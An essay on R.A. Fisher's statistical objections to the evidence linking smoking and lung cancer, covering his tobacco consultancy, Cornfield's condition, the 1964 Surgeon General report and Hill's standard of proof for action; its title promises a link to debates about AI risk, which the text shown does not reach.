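# R.A. Fisher's doubts about smoking and lung cancer, and demands for proof of AI risk

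## The evidence in 1957 and how Fisher entered the dispute

Ronald Aylmer Fisher (1890–1962) was an English statistician and geneticist who, in the last five years of his life, argued in public that nobody had yet shown cigarette smoking to cause lung cancer. The main medical bodies that had studied the question already disagreed, and later evidence supported them. Fisher was a consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers for at least part of the dispute. People still cite the episode when they argue about how much evidence a society needs before it acts on a danger, and some have recently done so with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

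Fisher's opinion carried weight because he had developed much of the method scientists use to draw conclusions from data. His best-known contribution is the randomised experiment. In a fertiliser trial, for example, the experimenter chooses at random which plots of wheat to treat, so that differences in soil or drainage are spread about equally between treated and untreated plots. The experimenter can then attribute to the fertiliser any difference in yield too large to be due to chance. Fisher also helped to found population genetics, held chairs in London and Cambridge, and had received the Royal Society's Royal, Darwin and Copley medals. Doctors who knew little statistics therefore had good reason to listen when he called a statistical argument unsound.

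Fisher's method of random assignment was hard to apply to smoking because researchers could not pick people at random and make them smoke for thirty years. They had to compare people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke.

### The studies

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis might explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The suspected causes were tobacco and air polluted by car exhaust, coal fires and the dust of newly tarred roads. The physician Richard Doll and the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out to test both on behalf of the Medical Research Council, the British state's funder of medical research.

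*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. The cases were 649 men and 60 women with lung cancer in twenty London hospitals. For each case, an interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, usually in the same hospital. A "smoker" was anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Among the men, 2 of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the controls. Among the women, the figures were 19 and 32. Of the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had been smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

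The usual measure of how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer is the relative risk, the rate of the disease among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers. A case-control study doesn't give these rates directly, because the investigators choose how many sick and how many healthy people to include, but it does give odds. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the controls. The first ratio is about 14 times the second, and for a rare disease that figure is close to the relative risk. The estimate is imprecise, since two more non-smokers among the cases would have halved it. Doll and Hill instead used their controls to estimate how many Londoners smoked how much. They arrived at relative risks from 6, for about three cigarettes a day, to 65, for about sixty, on assumptions they called "admittedly speculative".

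They also tried hard to find flaws in their own result. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and might have led them to report heavier smoking. This could be checked because the interviewers had wrongly believed that another 209 patients had lung cancer. The smoking habits recorded for those 209 matched those of the patients without lung cancer rather than those of the true cases, which is hard to reconcile with biased interviewing.

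That left the possibility of a confounder, a third factor that is associated with both the exposure and the disease and so can produce an association between them. City air is the obvious candidate, because people in cities smoked more and breathed dirtier air than people in the country. In this study, though, more of the lung cancer patients than of the controls came from small towns and the countryside, so place of residence should have weakened the link. Doll and Hill also considered the two explanations that Fisher would later press, that the disease leads people to smoke or that a common cause produces both. They rejected the first because the smoking came before the symptoms, and the second, on weaker grounds, because they could not think of such a cause. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing the disease.

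Critics disliked the method itself, since it starts with sick people and relies on memory. A cohort study avoids this by recording people's habits first and then counting who falls ill or dies. In October 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every registered doctor in Britain, and 40,701 replied. Their first report, in 1954, already had lung cancer deaths rising with the amount smoked. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a statement by the US Surgeon General, gives the results that followed in 1956, after four and a half years, for men aged 35 and over:

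| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 |
| Light smokers | 47 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 |
| Heavy smokers (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 |

Dividing the heavy smokers' death rate of 166 by the nonsmokers' rate of 7 gives a relative risk of about 24. Men who had quit smoking had lower rates than men who continued, and among former smokers the rate was lowest for those who had quit at least ten years earlier. The table is based on 84 lung cancer deaths, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the steady rise in the death rate with the amount smoked.

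The American study was larger. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, of the American Cancer Society, enrolled 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 in early 1952 and followed them for 44 months. Burney reports a lung cancer death rate of 12.8 per 100,000 man-years among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among those who had smoked only cigarettes, a relative risk of 10. Counting only well-established diagnoses, and leaving out one type of tumour that seemed less tied to smoking, the death rate among men who smoked two packs a day or more was 64 times the rate among men who had never smoked, though the rate for men who had never smoked came from four deaths. The link held in the countryside as well as in large cities, which counts against air pollution as the whole explanation. In 1954, before the full results were in, Hammond and Horn wrote that in their opinion the association reflected cause and effect,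 according to the American Cancer Society's *The study that helped spur the US stop smoking movement*.

By the middle of 1957, several case-control studies and two large cohort studies in different countries had linked smoking to lung cancer. No one had run or would run a randomised experiment.

### Fisher's letters and papers, 1957 to 1959

Official bodies took a firmer position that year. An American study group, which four cancer and heart organisations had set up in 1956, declared it established "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking causes the most common type of lung tumour. The Medical Research Council was a little more guarded and called direct cause and effect "the most reasonable interpretation" of the evidence. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Cook, 1980), a lecture on Fisher's part in the dispute, dates the Council's statement to 29 June 1957. The *British Medical Journal* printed the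 statement in the same issue as an editorial that called for "all the modern devices of publicity" to make the public aware of the dangers of cigarettes.

Fisher's reply, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), appeared in the journal on 6 July. It was short and angry, mostly about the call for publicity. On the science he was milder than his reputation suggests. He wrote that about five years earlier he had thought there was "a good prima facie case" for further investigation, but he denied that anyone had since settled the matter. Dr Robert McCurdy objected that Fisher had named no alternative explanation. In a second letter, on 3 August, Fisher named two: that a pre-cancerous condition makes people want to smoke, and the common-cause hypothesis, that a person's genes influence both the wish to smoke and the risk of lung cancer.

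Fisher spent the next year developing the genetic idea. He published two long papers in the *Centennial Review*, an American quarterly, in the spring and summer of 1958, and two letters in *Nature*, on 12 July and 30 August, with data on the smoking habits of twins. In 1959 the Edinburgh firm Oliver and Boyd collected the papers and letters in a pamphlet, to which Fisher added a note on inhaling and a preface. By then his position was firmer than doubt, and in the preface he wrote of "fallacious conclusions" and a "terrifying propaganda".

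### The consultancy and the question of motive

On 8 July 1957, two days after the first letter, a member of Parliament asked whether the Medical Research Council would study a report by Fisher on the smoking statistics. The minister's answer, in Hansard (1957), describes Fisher as "one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee". The committee was the British tobacco industry's research body, founded in 1956 according to the Wellcome Collection's *Tobacco Research Council*, the archive entry for its successor. The entry also shows that the industry gave money to a leading cancer charity, which by February 1958 was worried enough about this association to set up a sub-committee on it.

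Fisher's work for the Committee therefore began between 1956 and early July 1957. Hansard gives no starting date or fee. In the *Nature* letters, Fisher thanks two colleagues, Otmar von Verschuer and Eliot Slater, for the twin data but names no funder. By present-day standards, the consultancy is a serious omission from all four of his letters to the journals and from the pamphlet's page about him, which lists his medals and chairs.

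Fisher's remark about his views of "five years ago" would date some of his reservations to about 1952, well before the Committee existed. But he wrote it in July 1957, when he was almost certainly already a consultant, and he claimed only to have thought in 1952 that the case deserved more study, as many people did then. He brought the genetic explanation, the part of his position that was distinctly his own, into the dispute only after the consultancy was public.

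*When Genius Errs* (Stolley, 1991) is the harshest of the later assessments. Stolley, an epidemiologist, faults Fisher for refusing to look at the whole body of data, and thinks that the consultancy, personal and professional conflicts and Fisher's own smoking may all have influenced his views. He also gives more ordinary reasons, namely that Fisher had just retired and had little to occupy him, thought medicine neglected genetics, and distrusted case-control studies because they lacked randomisation. The historian Robert Proctor, who has written at length on the cigarette companies' deceptions, judges Fisher more gently. He suspects that the tobacco executives knew better and that Fisher was merely naive, according to Andrew Gelman's *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*

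Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who had both worked with Fisher, defended him in their memoir for the Royal Society, writing that people who blamed tobacco money for his position misjudged him. They granted that he was willing to take a fee, but traced his interest in the dispute to a dislike of puritanism in all its forms, and perhaps to the comfort he had always found in tobacco.

None of these accounts describes Fisher as insincere. They differ over how much money and habit influenced his judgement. A record of his fees would not settle this, because it could not show what he would have written without them. The timing rules out the simplest defence, that he was an outsider with no stake, but it does not show that anyone bought his opinion.

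### What an industry gains from a sincere doubter

The American tobacco companies had settled on their approach before Fisher wrote about smoking. In December 1953, after press reports that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of six firms met the public relations company Hill & Knowlton in New York. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which one mattered, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. It also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to be led by the geneticist Clarence Cook Little. A memo from the industry's lobby group later described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

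For this purpose a sincere doubter is more useful than a hired one, and he need not say anything false. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out how effective such a strategy can be. Scientists in the model choose between a familiar treatment A, which works half the time, and a new treatment B, which is slightly better, though they do not know that. Those who think B is probably better test it, share their results with their neighbours in a network, and use Bayes' rule to update their confidence on the evidence. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A.

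An example shows why this misleads. Suppose that B works 55% of the time and that twenty scientists each try it on ten patients. By chance alone, about a quarter of the studies will record more failures than successes. Say that five studies record four successes each and the other fifteen record six each. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Two policy makers start out 25% confident that B is better. Although all the studies are honest and both policy makers reason correctly from what they see, the one who sees all twenty studies ends up about 95% confident, and the one who sees only the five unfavorable ones ends up about 4% confident.

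In the full model, the policy makers also hear from some scientists directly, whose evidence can conflict with what the propagandist shares. Weatherall and colleagues found that the policy makers often still grow nearly certain of the falsehood while the scientists converge on the truth. Policy makers do better if they consult more scientists, if the studies are large, or if B is much better than A. The propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the favorable ones, which works best with many very small studies. In many cases, though, sharing other people's results is more effective, and it costs less.

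The model fits the tobacco case imperfectly. Its propagandist runs out of material when an effect is very large, as a tenfold relative risk is, and by 1957 the industry had no collection of large cohort studies that had failed to find the link. It could instead circulate the judgement of distinguished sceptics and any findings the main theory had not yet explained. Burney quotes Little's accurate report that in many experiments animals inhaled smoke and did not develop the usual human lung tumour. Fisher's argument from the twins appears a few lines later as a separate objection.

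Fisher suited this use unusually well. The companies did not have to invent his objections or tell him what to write, and his reputation carried more weight than any they could have built. The mechanism works even if he doubted first and took the fee afterwards, because a firm can shift public belief by finding experts who already lean towards its view and helping them to be heard, without changing any expert's mind.

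## Fisher's statistical arguments, tested one by one

### Randomisation and the three explanations

All of Fisher's arguments start from the undisputed fact that the people in the studies had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) borrowed an example from the statistician Udny Yule, who had noticed that Britain had many divorces in the years when it imported many apples. The correlation was strong, but no one thought the apples caused the divorces. When A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some third thing may cause both. An experimenter who assigns A by throwing dice knows that the dice determined who got A, and can rule out the last two explanations "at a blow". The smoking studies did not assign smoking at random, so all three explanations remained possible.

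Fisher did not blame the researchers, who could not have run such an experiment. He also granted that astronomers manage without experiments and that John Snow had traced cholera to contaminated water. In such fields, he thought, researchers must look for "sidelights", further facts that fit one explanation better than another. He complained that nineteen studies had by then confirmed the link, all with the same kind of evidence.

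This is about half right. A hidden confounder would bias all nineteen studies in the same way, and a twentieth would not expose it. But the studies did not share all their weaknesses. Cohort studies, unlike case-control studies, do not rely on patients' memories. Their weakness, which the American statistician Joseph Berkson stressed, is that the non-smokers who take part may be unusually healthy to begin with. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how researchers answered him. If selection had produced the gap between smokers and non-smokers, the gap should have shrunk over time, but the link was stronger in the later part of the follow-up.

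Fisher had a clever reply to two of the most persuasive findings, that heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers and that men who quit had less than men who carried on. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) called these "only reiteration of the main association". If genes make some people both keen smokers and prone to cancer, the keenest smokers should be the most prone, and people who find it easy to stop should be less so. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't by itself explain why death rates were lowest among the men who had quit longest ago. A person's genes do not change after he quits, so Fisher would have to suppose that these men had safer genes than the men who quit later. No such assumption is needed if smoke does the damage.

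Fisher made a fair attempt to argue that early cancer could lead people to smoke. Doll and Hill had answered that smoking came before the symptoms, but Fisher pointed out that a pre-cancerous condition, with slight chronic inflammation, exists for years before any symptom. He reasoned that people reach for a cigarette when something mildly irritates them, so an irritation they cannot consciously feel might have the same effect. But Fisher himself wrote of "the fifteen years of approaching lung cancer", and in a 1955 survey, American men had typically started smoking at 18 or 19. A condition that begins at 45 cannot explain why a man who falls ill at 60 took up cigarettes as a teenager. At most it could explain why he smoked more in middle age. Fisher thought a common cause was more likely.

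### Inhaling

Fisher's best evidence came from a 1950 study by his opponents, Doll and Hill, who had asked every smoker whether he or she inhaled. Of the 688 smokers with lung cancer, 61.6% said yes, compared with 67.2% of the 650 smokers among the controls. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, the percentage should be higher among the smokers with cancer.

The full argument is stronger than those two percentages suggest. Fisher noted that in Britain heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers and got more lung cancer, so inhaling should have been more common among the cancer patients even if it had no effect. He obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. If inhalers had had cancer as often as non-inhalers, about 445 of the inhaling men in the study would have been cancer patients. The actual number was 399. Fisher put the odds of a gap that large arising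 by chance at about one in a hundred, and asked with heavy sarcasm why the Medical Research Council had not told the public that inhaling prevents lung cancer. He did not believe that it does, but argued that anyone who infers from the data that smoking causes lung cancer must also infer that inhaling prevents it.

He also unfairly accused Doll and Hill of saying as little about the result as possible. They gave the percentages in a section headed "Inhaling", and added that the difference disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, pointed out that the finding was unexpected. Fisher had a better case when he complained that Doll and Hill did not ask about inhaling in the questionnaire they sent to British doctors in 1951, since doctors would have known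 what the word meant. They started to collect the information in 1958.

Later studies mostly contradicted Fisher's argument about inhaling. By 1963 four case-control studies had found more lung cancer among inhalers, though in two of them the difference narrowed as the number of cigarettes rose. According to Time magazine, Hammond reported that the death rate was tied even more closely to depth of inhaling than to the amount smoked, although he was counting deaths from all causes. But among heavy smokers, men who said they inhaled still had a lower risk of lung cancer than men who said they did not.

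*Inhaling and lung cancer* (1983) offers an explanation based on blood tests. Carbon monoxide from smoke binds to haemoglobin, so its level in the blood, adjusted for the brand of cigarette, shows how much smoke a person takes in. In 2,108 men, heavy smokers took in more than light smokers, even among those who said they did not inhale. Many self-described non-inhalers were therefore taking in plenty of smoke. Heavy smokers who inhale deeply may also carry the smoke past the main airways, so that less tar settles there, though the evidence for this was indirect.

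Fisher had therefore found a real pattern but concluded too much from it. He thought that even equal cancer rates among inhalers and non-inhalers would be "a fair knock-out" for his opponents' theory. That follows only if people's answers sort them correctly by how much smoke they take in, and if deeper inhaling puts more smoke on the tissue where tumours begin. Neither was safe to assume. Philip Burch, a sceptic who kept up the argument into the 1970s, concluded in *The Biology of Cancer* that evidence on inhaling cannot settle every causal hypothesis. This limits what Fisher could conclude from that evidence as much as it limits what his opponents could.

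He made a similar argument about pipe and cigar smokers, who had much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers, and called attempts to explain the difference "special pleading". But pipe and cigar smokers seldom inhale, which can explain the difference, and they do get more cancers of the lip and mouth, where their smoke goes.

### Trends in men and women

Lung cancer had risen along with cigarette sales, but better diagnosis had inflated the figures by an unknown amount. Fisher got round this problem by comparing men with women. The same doctors examined both sexes with the same X-ray machines, so any change in diagnosis should cancel out. Over fifty years, he said, smoking had increased greatly among women and little among men. Yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. He concluded that the theory blaming increased smoking for the rise was "not even tenable".

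In this argument, Fisher had the trend right but left out the delay between taking up smoking and developing cancer, which runs to decades. British figures that Doll and Hill quote show male deaths rising from 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–9, and female deaths only from 0.7 to 2.5. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1991) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The smoking gun of eugenics*, saying that the argument was sound but the data were wrong.

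In the United States, women began to smoke in large numbers only in the 1920s and 1930s. The 1955 survey found that 67.5% of women had never smoked, against 22.9% of men. Women over 65 who smoked had typically started at about 40, while men of that age had started at about 19. Most women old enough to be at serious risk in 1957 had therefore smoked for a short time or not at all. Hammond later said, in Time's *The Smoking Woman*, that women also inhaled less deeply. One analysis found that men's lung cancer deaths in 1953 were five times women's, but only 1.4 times after allowing for the difference in smoking. Men's habits had also changed more than Fisher allowed, since many had switched from pipes and cigars to cigarettes.

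The delay also implies that women's lung cancer deaths should rise as men's had, about a generation later, and they did. The US Surgeon General (1982) reported that the lung cancer death rate was rising faster in women than in men, much as the men's rate had risen some thirty years before, and that the women's rate would soon pass their rate for breast cancer.

Fisher could not have seen those figures, but he could have noticed the gap in his reasoning without them, because in one of his letters to *Nature* he described the theory he was attacking as one in which smoke induces a cancer "after a long interval". He also had no better explanation for the trend. He admitted that genes could not explain the rise and suggested the growth of cities, but then said that one would expect urbanisation to affect both sexes alike. By that reasoning, urbanisation could not explain why men's rates had risen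 faster than women's.

### The twins

Fisher favoured the common-cause hypothesis and looked for data on it. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported on male German twins, and seven weeks later he added British twins, mostly women, in a second letter.

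| Twin pairs | Number | Alike in smoking | Partly alike | Clearly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, identical | 51 | 33 | 6 | 12 |
| German, fraternal | 31 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| British, identical | 53 | 44 | – | 9 |
| British, fraternal | 18 | 9 | – | 9 |

About a quarter of the identical German pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with half of the fraternal pairs. A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other, or might feel that people expected them to behave alike. Fisher did consider this objection, although Gould, who also makes it, says he hardly did. Fisher had a decent answer in the data on British twins. Of the 53 identical pairs, 27 had been separated at birth or soon after, and 23 of those had similar smoking habits, compared with 21 of the 26 pairs brought up together. The numbers are small, and separated twins can still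 grow up in similar homes, but the conclusion that genes influence smoking was reasonable, and later research supports it.

The twin data gave Fisher's argument little support. For genes to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, they must influence smoking, and largely the same genes must influence lung cancer by some route other than smoking. The twin data bear only on the first of these conditions, and neither letter records whether any of the twins had cancer. Fisher argued by analogy that, because different strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, groups of people with different genes "would be expected to differ in cancer incidence". That may be so, but the analogy doesn't show how large the difference would be, or whether smokers' genes would raise their risk or lower it. And if smoking does cause lung cancer, genes that make people smoke will raise their risk of it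 anyway, so the twin data fit both theories equally well.

### Cornfield's condition

Whether a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer turned out to depend on how unevenly it was spread between smokers and non-smokers. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues calculated how uneven the spread would have to be to produce the relative risks that the studies had found.

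Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a factor X, such as a gene, multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by r. A share p1 of smokers carry X, and a share p0 of non-smokers. Take the risk of someone without X as 1. The average risk among smokers is then p1·r for the carriers plus 1 − p1 for the rest, and the same sum with p0 gives the average for non-smokers. A study would observe a relative risk of

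(p1·r + 1 − p1) / (p0·r + 1 − p0)

This equals (1 + p1(r − 1)) / (1 + p0(r − 1)), which is 1 when r is 1. As r grows, the leading 1s in the numerator and denominator matter less, and the ratio rises towards p1/p0 but never reaches it. So however dangerous X is, it cannot produce a relative risk greater than p1/p0. It cannot produce one greater than r either, because the smokers' average risk is at most r and the non-smokers' is at least 1.

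Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a factor, X, that multiplies risk by 20. The smokers' average is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 = 18.1 and the non-smokers' is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 = 2.9, which gives a relative risk of about 6.2. Even these extreme assumptions fall short of the roughly ninefold risk seen in smokers, and raising the multiplier to 100 gives only 8.3. If half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carried X, it would have to multiply risk by 161 to produce a ninefold difference. For the heaviest smokers, Zwahlen gives a relative risk of about 60. For X to explain that, fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could carry it, even if every one of those smokers did.

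The condition states only how closely a factor, whether one gene or many acting together, would have to be tied to smoking to explain the link with lung cancer. It doesn't prove that no such factor exists. Cornfield and his colleagues argued that nobody had identified a factor that came close to meeting it. Their summary, which Schield reproduces on a website about statistical literacy, says that no such agent "has been found or suggested". City air, the most obvious candidate, fell well short.

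The size of the relative risk is also the best answer to the example of apples and divorces. "Correlation is not causation" applies equally to a relative risk of 1.2 and one of 20, but a modest confounder can easily produce the first, while only a very strange one could produce the second. In his 1958 lecture, Fisher says that smokers were "more common" among the cancer patients, but he never says how much higher their risk was than that of non-smokers.

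### The genes Fisher predicted

Half a century later, geneticists found something very like what Fisher had in mind, a gene linked to both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008 three research groups scanned the DNA of thousands of people and reported that variants on chromosome 15 are linked to lung cancer. The variants lie in and near CHRNA5, a gene for part of the receptor through which nicotine acts on nerve cells. Smokers who carry them tend to smoke about one extra cigarette a day for each copy.

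One copy of the risk variant raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%, and two copies by about 80%. A confounder cannot produce a relative risk greater than its own, so this one could not produce more than about 1.8 even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any. Smokers and non-smokers actually differ only slightly in how often they carry it. If 15% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had two copies, the variant would create a relative risk of 1.04. Much of its effect on cancer probably comes from smoking anyway, because carriers take in more nicotine and therefore more smoke. Studies of people who have never smoked have found little or no extra risk from the variant.

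Twins offer a more direct test that does not depend on knowing which genes are involved. If genes explain the link, identical twins should get lung cancer equally often even when only one of them smokes. The Nordic Twin Study of Cancer, which followed more than 115,000 twins for a median of 28 years, reported in 2017 that in such pairs the twin who had smoked was about five times as likely to develop the disease. The plausible range is wide, from 2 to 14, because few identical pairs differ in this way. But the figure for fraternal pairs was also about five, and if shared genes had been producing the association, it should have been much weaker in identical twins than in fraternal ones. StatsChat (2013), a blog by statisticians in New Zealand, had already concluded from earlier twin and genetic studies that genes contribute too little to lung cancer to explain the correlation.

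### What Fisher's defenders and critics get right

Fisher's defenders have a decent case that his logic was sound. In 1950, when the evidence came mainly from hospital interviews, confounding was a real possibility, and Fisher was right that more interviews would not remove it. He guessed correctly that genes influence smoking. He also named two lines of research that could count against him, on inhaling and on the genetics of smokers, which many sceptics do not do. Gould, who does not admire Fisher's campaign, finds no fault with his reasoning that a correlation alone leaves three explanations open, and says that nobody could blame Fisher if he had stopped at a warning.

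Stolley is right that Fisher drew conclusions too early and left out much of the evidence. In his 1958 lecture, Fisher mentions the survey of 40,000 British doctors only to complain that it left out the question about inhaling. He gives none of its death rates, although Doll and Hill had published them two years before. Gould is also right that Fisher applied a double standard. Fisher would not accept thousands of cases of lung cancer as evidence about its cause because nobody had randomised the smokers. Yet he treated a yes-or-no question about inhaling, from one of the same unrandomised studies, as enough to refute the theory, and he based his own explanation on 153 pairs of twins without reporting any cases of cancer among them.

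## From evidence to action: the 1964 verdict and the standard of proof

### Fisher's case against warnings

Fisher's objection to publicity is easier to sympathise with than his genetic theory, and does not depend on it. In his 1958 lecture, he described a smoker who cannot tell whether the danger is "infinitesimal or serious", does not much mind giving up cigarettes, and quits "as a kind of insurance". Fisher thought this perfectly rational and said it required no scientific proof. But he objected to using public money to plant fear in the minds of perhaps a hundred million smokers "without knowing for certain that they have anything to be afraid of". He therefore demanded proof for public campaigns, on the principle that no costly action on a risk is justified until the evidence for the risk is conclusive.

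Fisher thought a warning would frighten many people who would keep smoking anyway, because cigarettes are hard to give up. He also thought that accepting a false explanation would end the search for the true one. He complained that well-funded researchers had neglected inhaling, the genetics of smokers and the higher rate of lung cancer in towns, and he put this neglect down to overconfidence. In *Nature*, he warned that people who blamed cigarettes might fail to notice, and so fail to prevent, "other and more genuine causes".

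Both harms are possible, but the smoker in his example can insure himself only if he has heard that there may be a danger. Berridge's *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* traces Fisher's position partly to libertarian views, common at the time, that people should have the data and draw their own conclusions. But few smokers read the *British Medical Journal*. The fear about research also proved exaggerated, since the US Public Health Service named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in 1957 and went on to investigate air pollution extensively.

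The blog Isegoria repeats a common defence of Fisher, that he disputed only the certainty that smoking causes cancer, never the possibility. This fits his first letter, which called the cause only "possibly" imaginary, better than it fits his later writing. In the 1958 lecture he still did not claim that any explanation was proved, but he thought a common cause more likely than smoking, and said that the rise in lung cancer gave "not the least evidence" of being due to tobacco. The phrase "more genuine causes" implies that smoking was not a genuine one. Some readers took him to mean this, including a columnist in The Spectator (1959) who recommended his pamphlet and announced that there was "no evidence that smoking causes lung cancer".

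### How the committee reached its verdict

In June 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced that a committee of experts would review the whole question of smoking and health. *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, the opening part of the committee's report, describes how he chose its members. Health organisations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors. Each could strike out any name without giving a reason, which left the industry little ground to complain about the selection. They took particular care to remove people who had already taken a public position. Terry picked ten men from the remaining names, including the Harvard statistician William Cochran and a surgeon who also worked in genetics.

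The same organisations agreed that the committee would judge only how large the hazard was, and that other people with different skills would later recommend what to do about it. Fisher had treated these two questions as nearly the same.

The ten men spent fourteen months reviewing more than 7,000 articles and did no new research. The articles included animal experiments, autopsies, 29 case-control studies of lung cancer and seven cohort studies. The cohort studies covered 1,123,000 men, of whom 37,391 had died. The committee held that statistics alone cannot prove causation and that the final step is a matter of judgement. It used five criteria to guide that judgement and regarded none as sufficient by itself.

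Consistency and strength were the easiest criteria to meet. All but one of the case-control studies had found proportionately more smokers among the lung cancer patients, and the exception was a study of women. In the combined cohort studies, cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. Timing was not a serious difficulty either, since most men had taken up smoking decades before they fell ill.

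Specificity was harder to show, because smokers also died more often of many other diseases, and critics counted this against the theory. In his lecture *The Environment and Disease*, Austin Bradford Hill (1965) replied that if smoking raises deaths from other causes by 10, 20 or even 50%, but deaths from lung cancer by 900 to 1,000%, the effect is still specific in its size. The committee's figures fit this less neatly, since smokers died of bronchitis and emphysema at 6.1 times the rate of non-smokers, and of cancer of the larynx at 5.4 times. But smoke reaches those tissues too, so we would expect these results if smoke does the damage.

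Coherence means the causal explanation should fit what else is known about the disease. Americans smoked 138 cigarettes per person in 1910 and 3,986 in 1961, and annual lung cancer deaths rose from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962, though better diagnosis and an older population explain part of this. The committee thought the difference between men and women also fitted the causal explanation, although Fisher had used it as evidence against smoking as the cause. Pathologists had found abnormal cells, some of them probably precancerous, much more often in the airways of smokers, including smokers without lung cancer. Men who had quit had fewer of these cells than men who still smoked.

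Terry presented the verdict to more than 200 reporters on 11 January 1964, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*. The report's fourth chapter, *Summaries and Conclusions*, states that cigarette smoking is "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors". For women, the committee did not give a causal verdict but wrote that the data, "though less extensive, point in the same direction". No cohort study had yet published results for women.

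On the common-cause hypothesis, the committee granted that genes may influence both the smoking habit and a person's response to the carcinogens in smoke, but it found no evidence that they played an appreciable part in the great increase in lung cancer. Fisher had never claimed that they did, so this does not answer him. The committee came closer to Cornfield's reasoning when it distinguished between large and small risks. For diseases that killed smokers at only 1.2 to 2 times the rate of non-smokers, it accepted that part of the excess might come from genetic differences between the two groups.

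Coronary heart disease was one of these, with a relative risk of 1.7. The committee said that causation was "not proven", but thought it more prudent to assume it "than to suspend judgment until no uncertainty remains". Coronary disease accounted for 45% of the excess deaths among smokers and lung cancer for only 16%, so the committee was recommending caution about the largest part of the harm without claiming proof. Overall, it judged that smoking warranted "appropriate remedial action".

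The laws that followed were mild, and adults could still buy as many cigarettes as they liked. Congress passed an act in 1965 that required a health warning on cigarette packets, and another in 1969 that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, and warnings appeared on British packets in 1971.

### Hill's scale of evidence

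Hill gave his lecture on 14 January 1965 to doctors who dealt with occupational diseases. It is best known for a list of nine things to consider before calling an association causal. Five are the committee's criteria, and the other four are a risk that rises with the dose, biological plausibility, experimental evidence and analogy with known cases. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that people cite the lecture almost entirely for this list, which Hill did not intend as rules, and overlook his advice on making decisions.

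Hill thought that scientists should judge the evidence without regard to what hangs on the answer. People who have to act are in a different position, because some mistakes cost more than others. He gave these examples:

| Measure | Evidence Hill would want |
|---|---|
| Restricting a drug for morning sickness | Relatively slight |
| Replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace | Fair |
| Making people burn a fuel they dislike, or stop smoking or eating fats and sugar | Very strong |

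If the suspicion about the drug turns out to be wrong, neither the patient nor the manufacturer will be badly harmed. The measures in the last row, however, would interfere with the daily lives of millions of people. Even for those measures, Hill did not ask for every critic to be satisfied first. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" or to postpone acting on it.

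Hill's example is making people stop smoking. A warning leaves them free to carry on, so it should need much less evidence, yet Fisher wanted more certainty for a publicity campaign than Hill wanted for forcing people to quit.

### A threshold for action

The idea behind Hill's scale can be written as a rule. A measure costs C whether or not the risk is real, and prevents a loss B if it is. If p is the probability that the risk is real, the expected benefit is p × B, so the measure is worth taking when p × B exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/B. B includes only the harm that the measure would prevent, which is a small part of the total harm for a warning that most people ignore.

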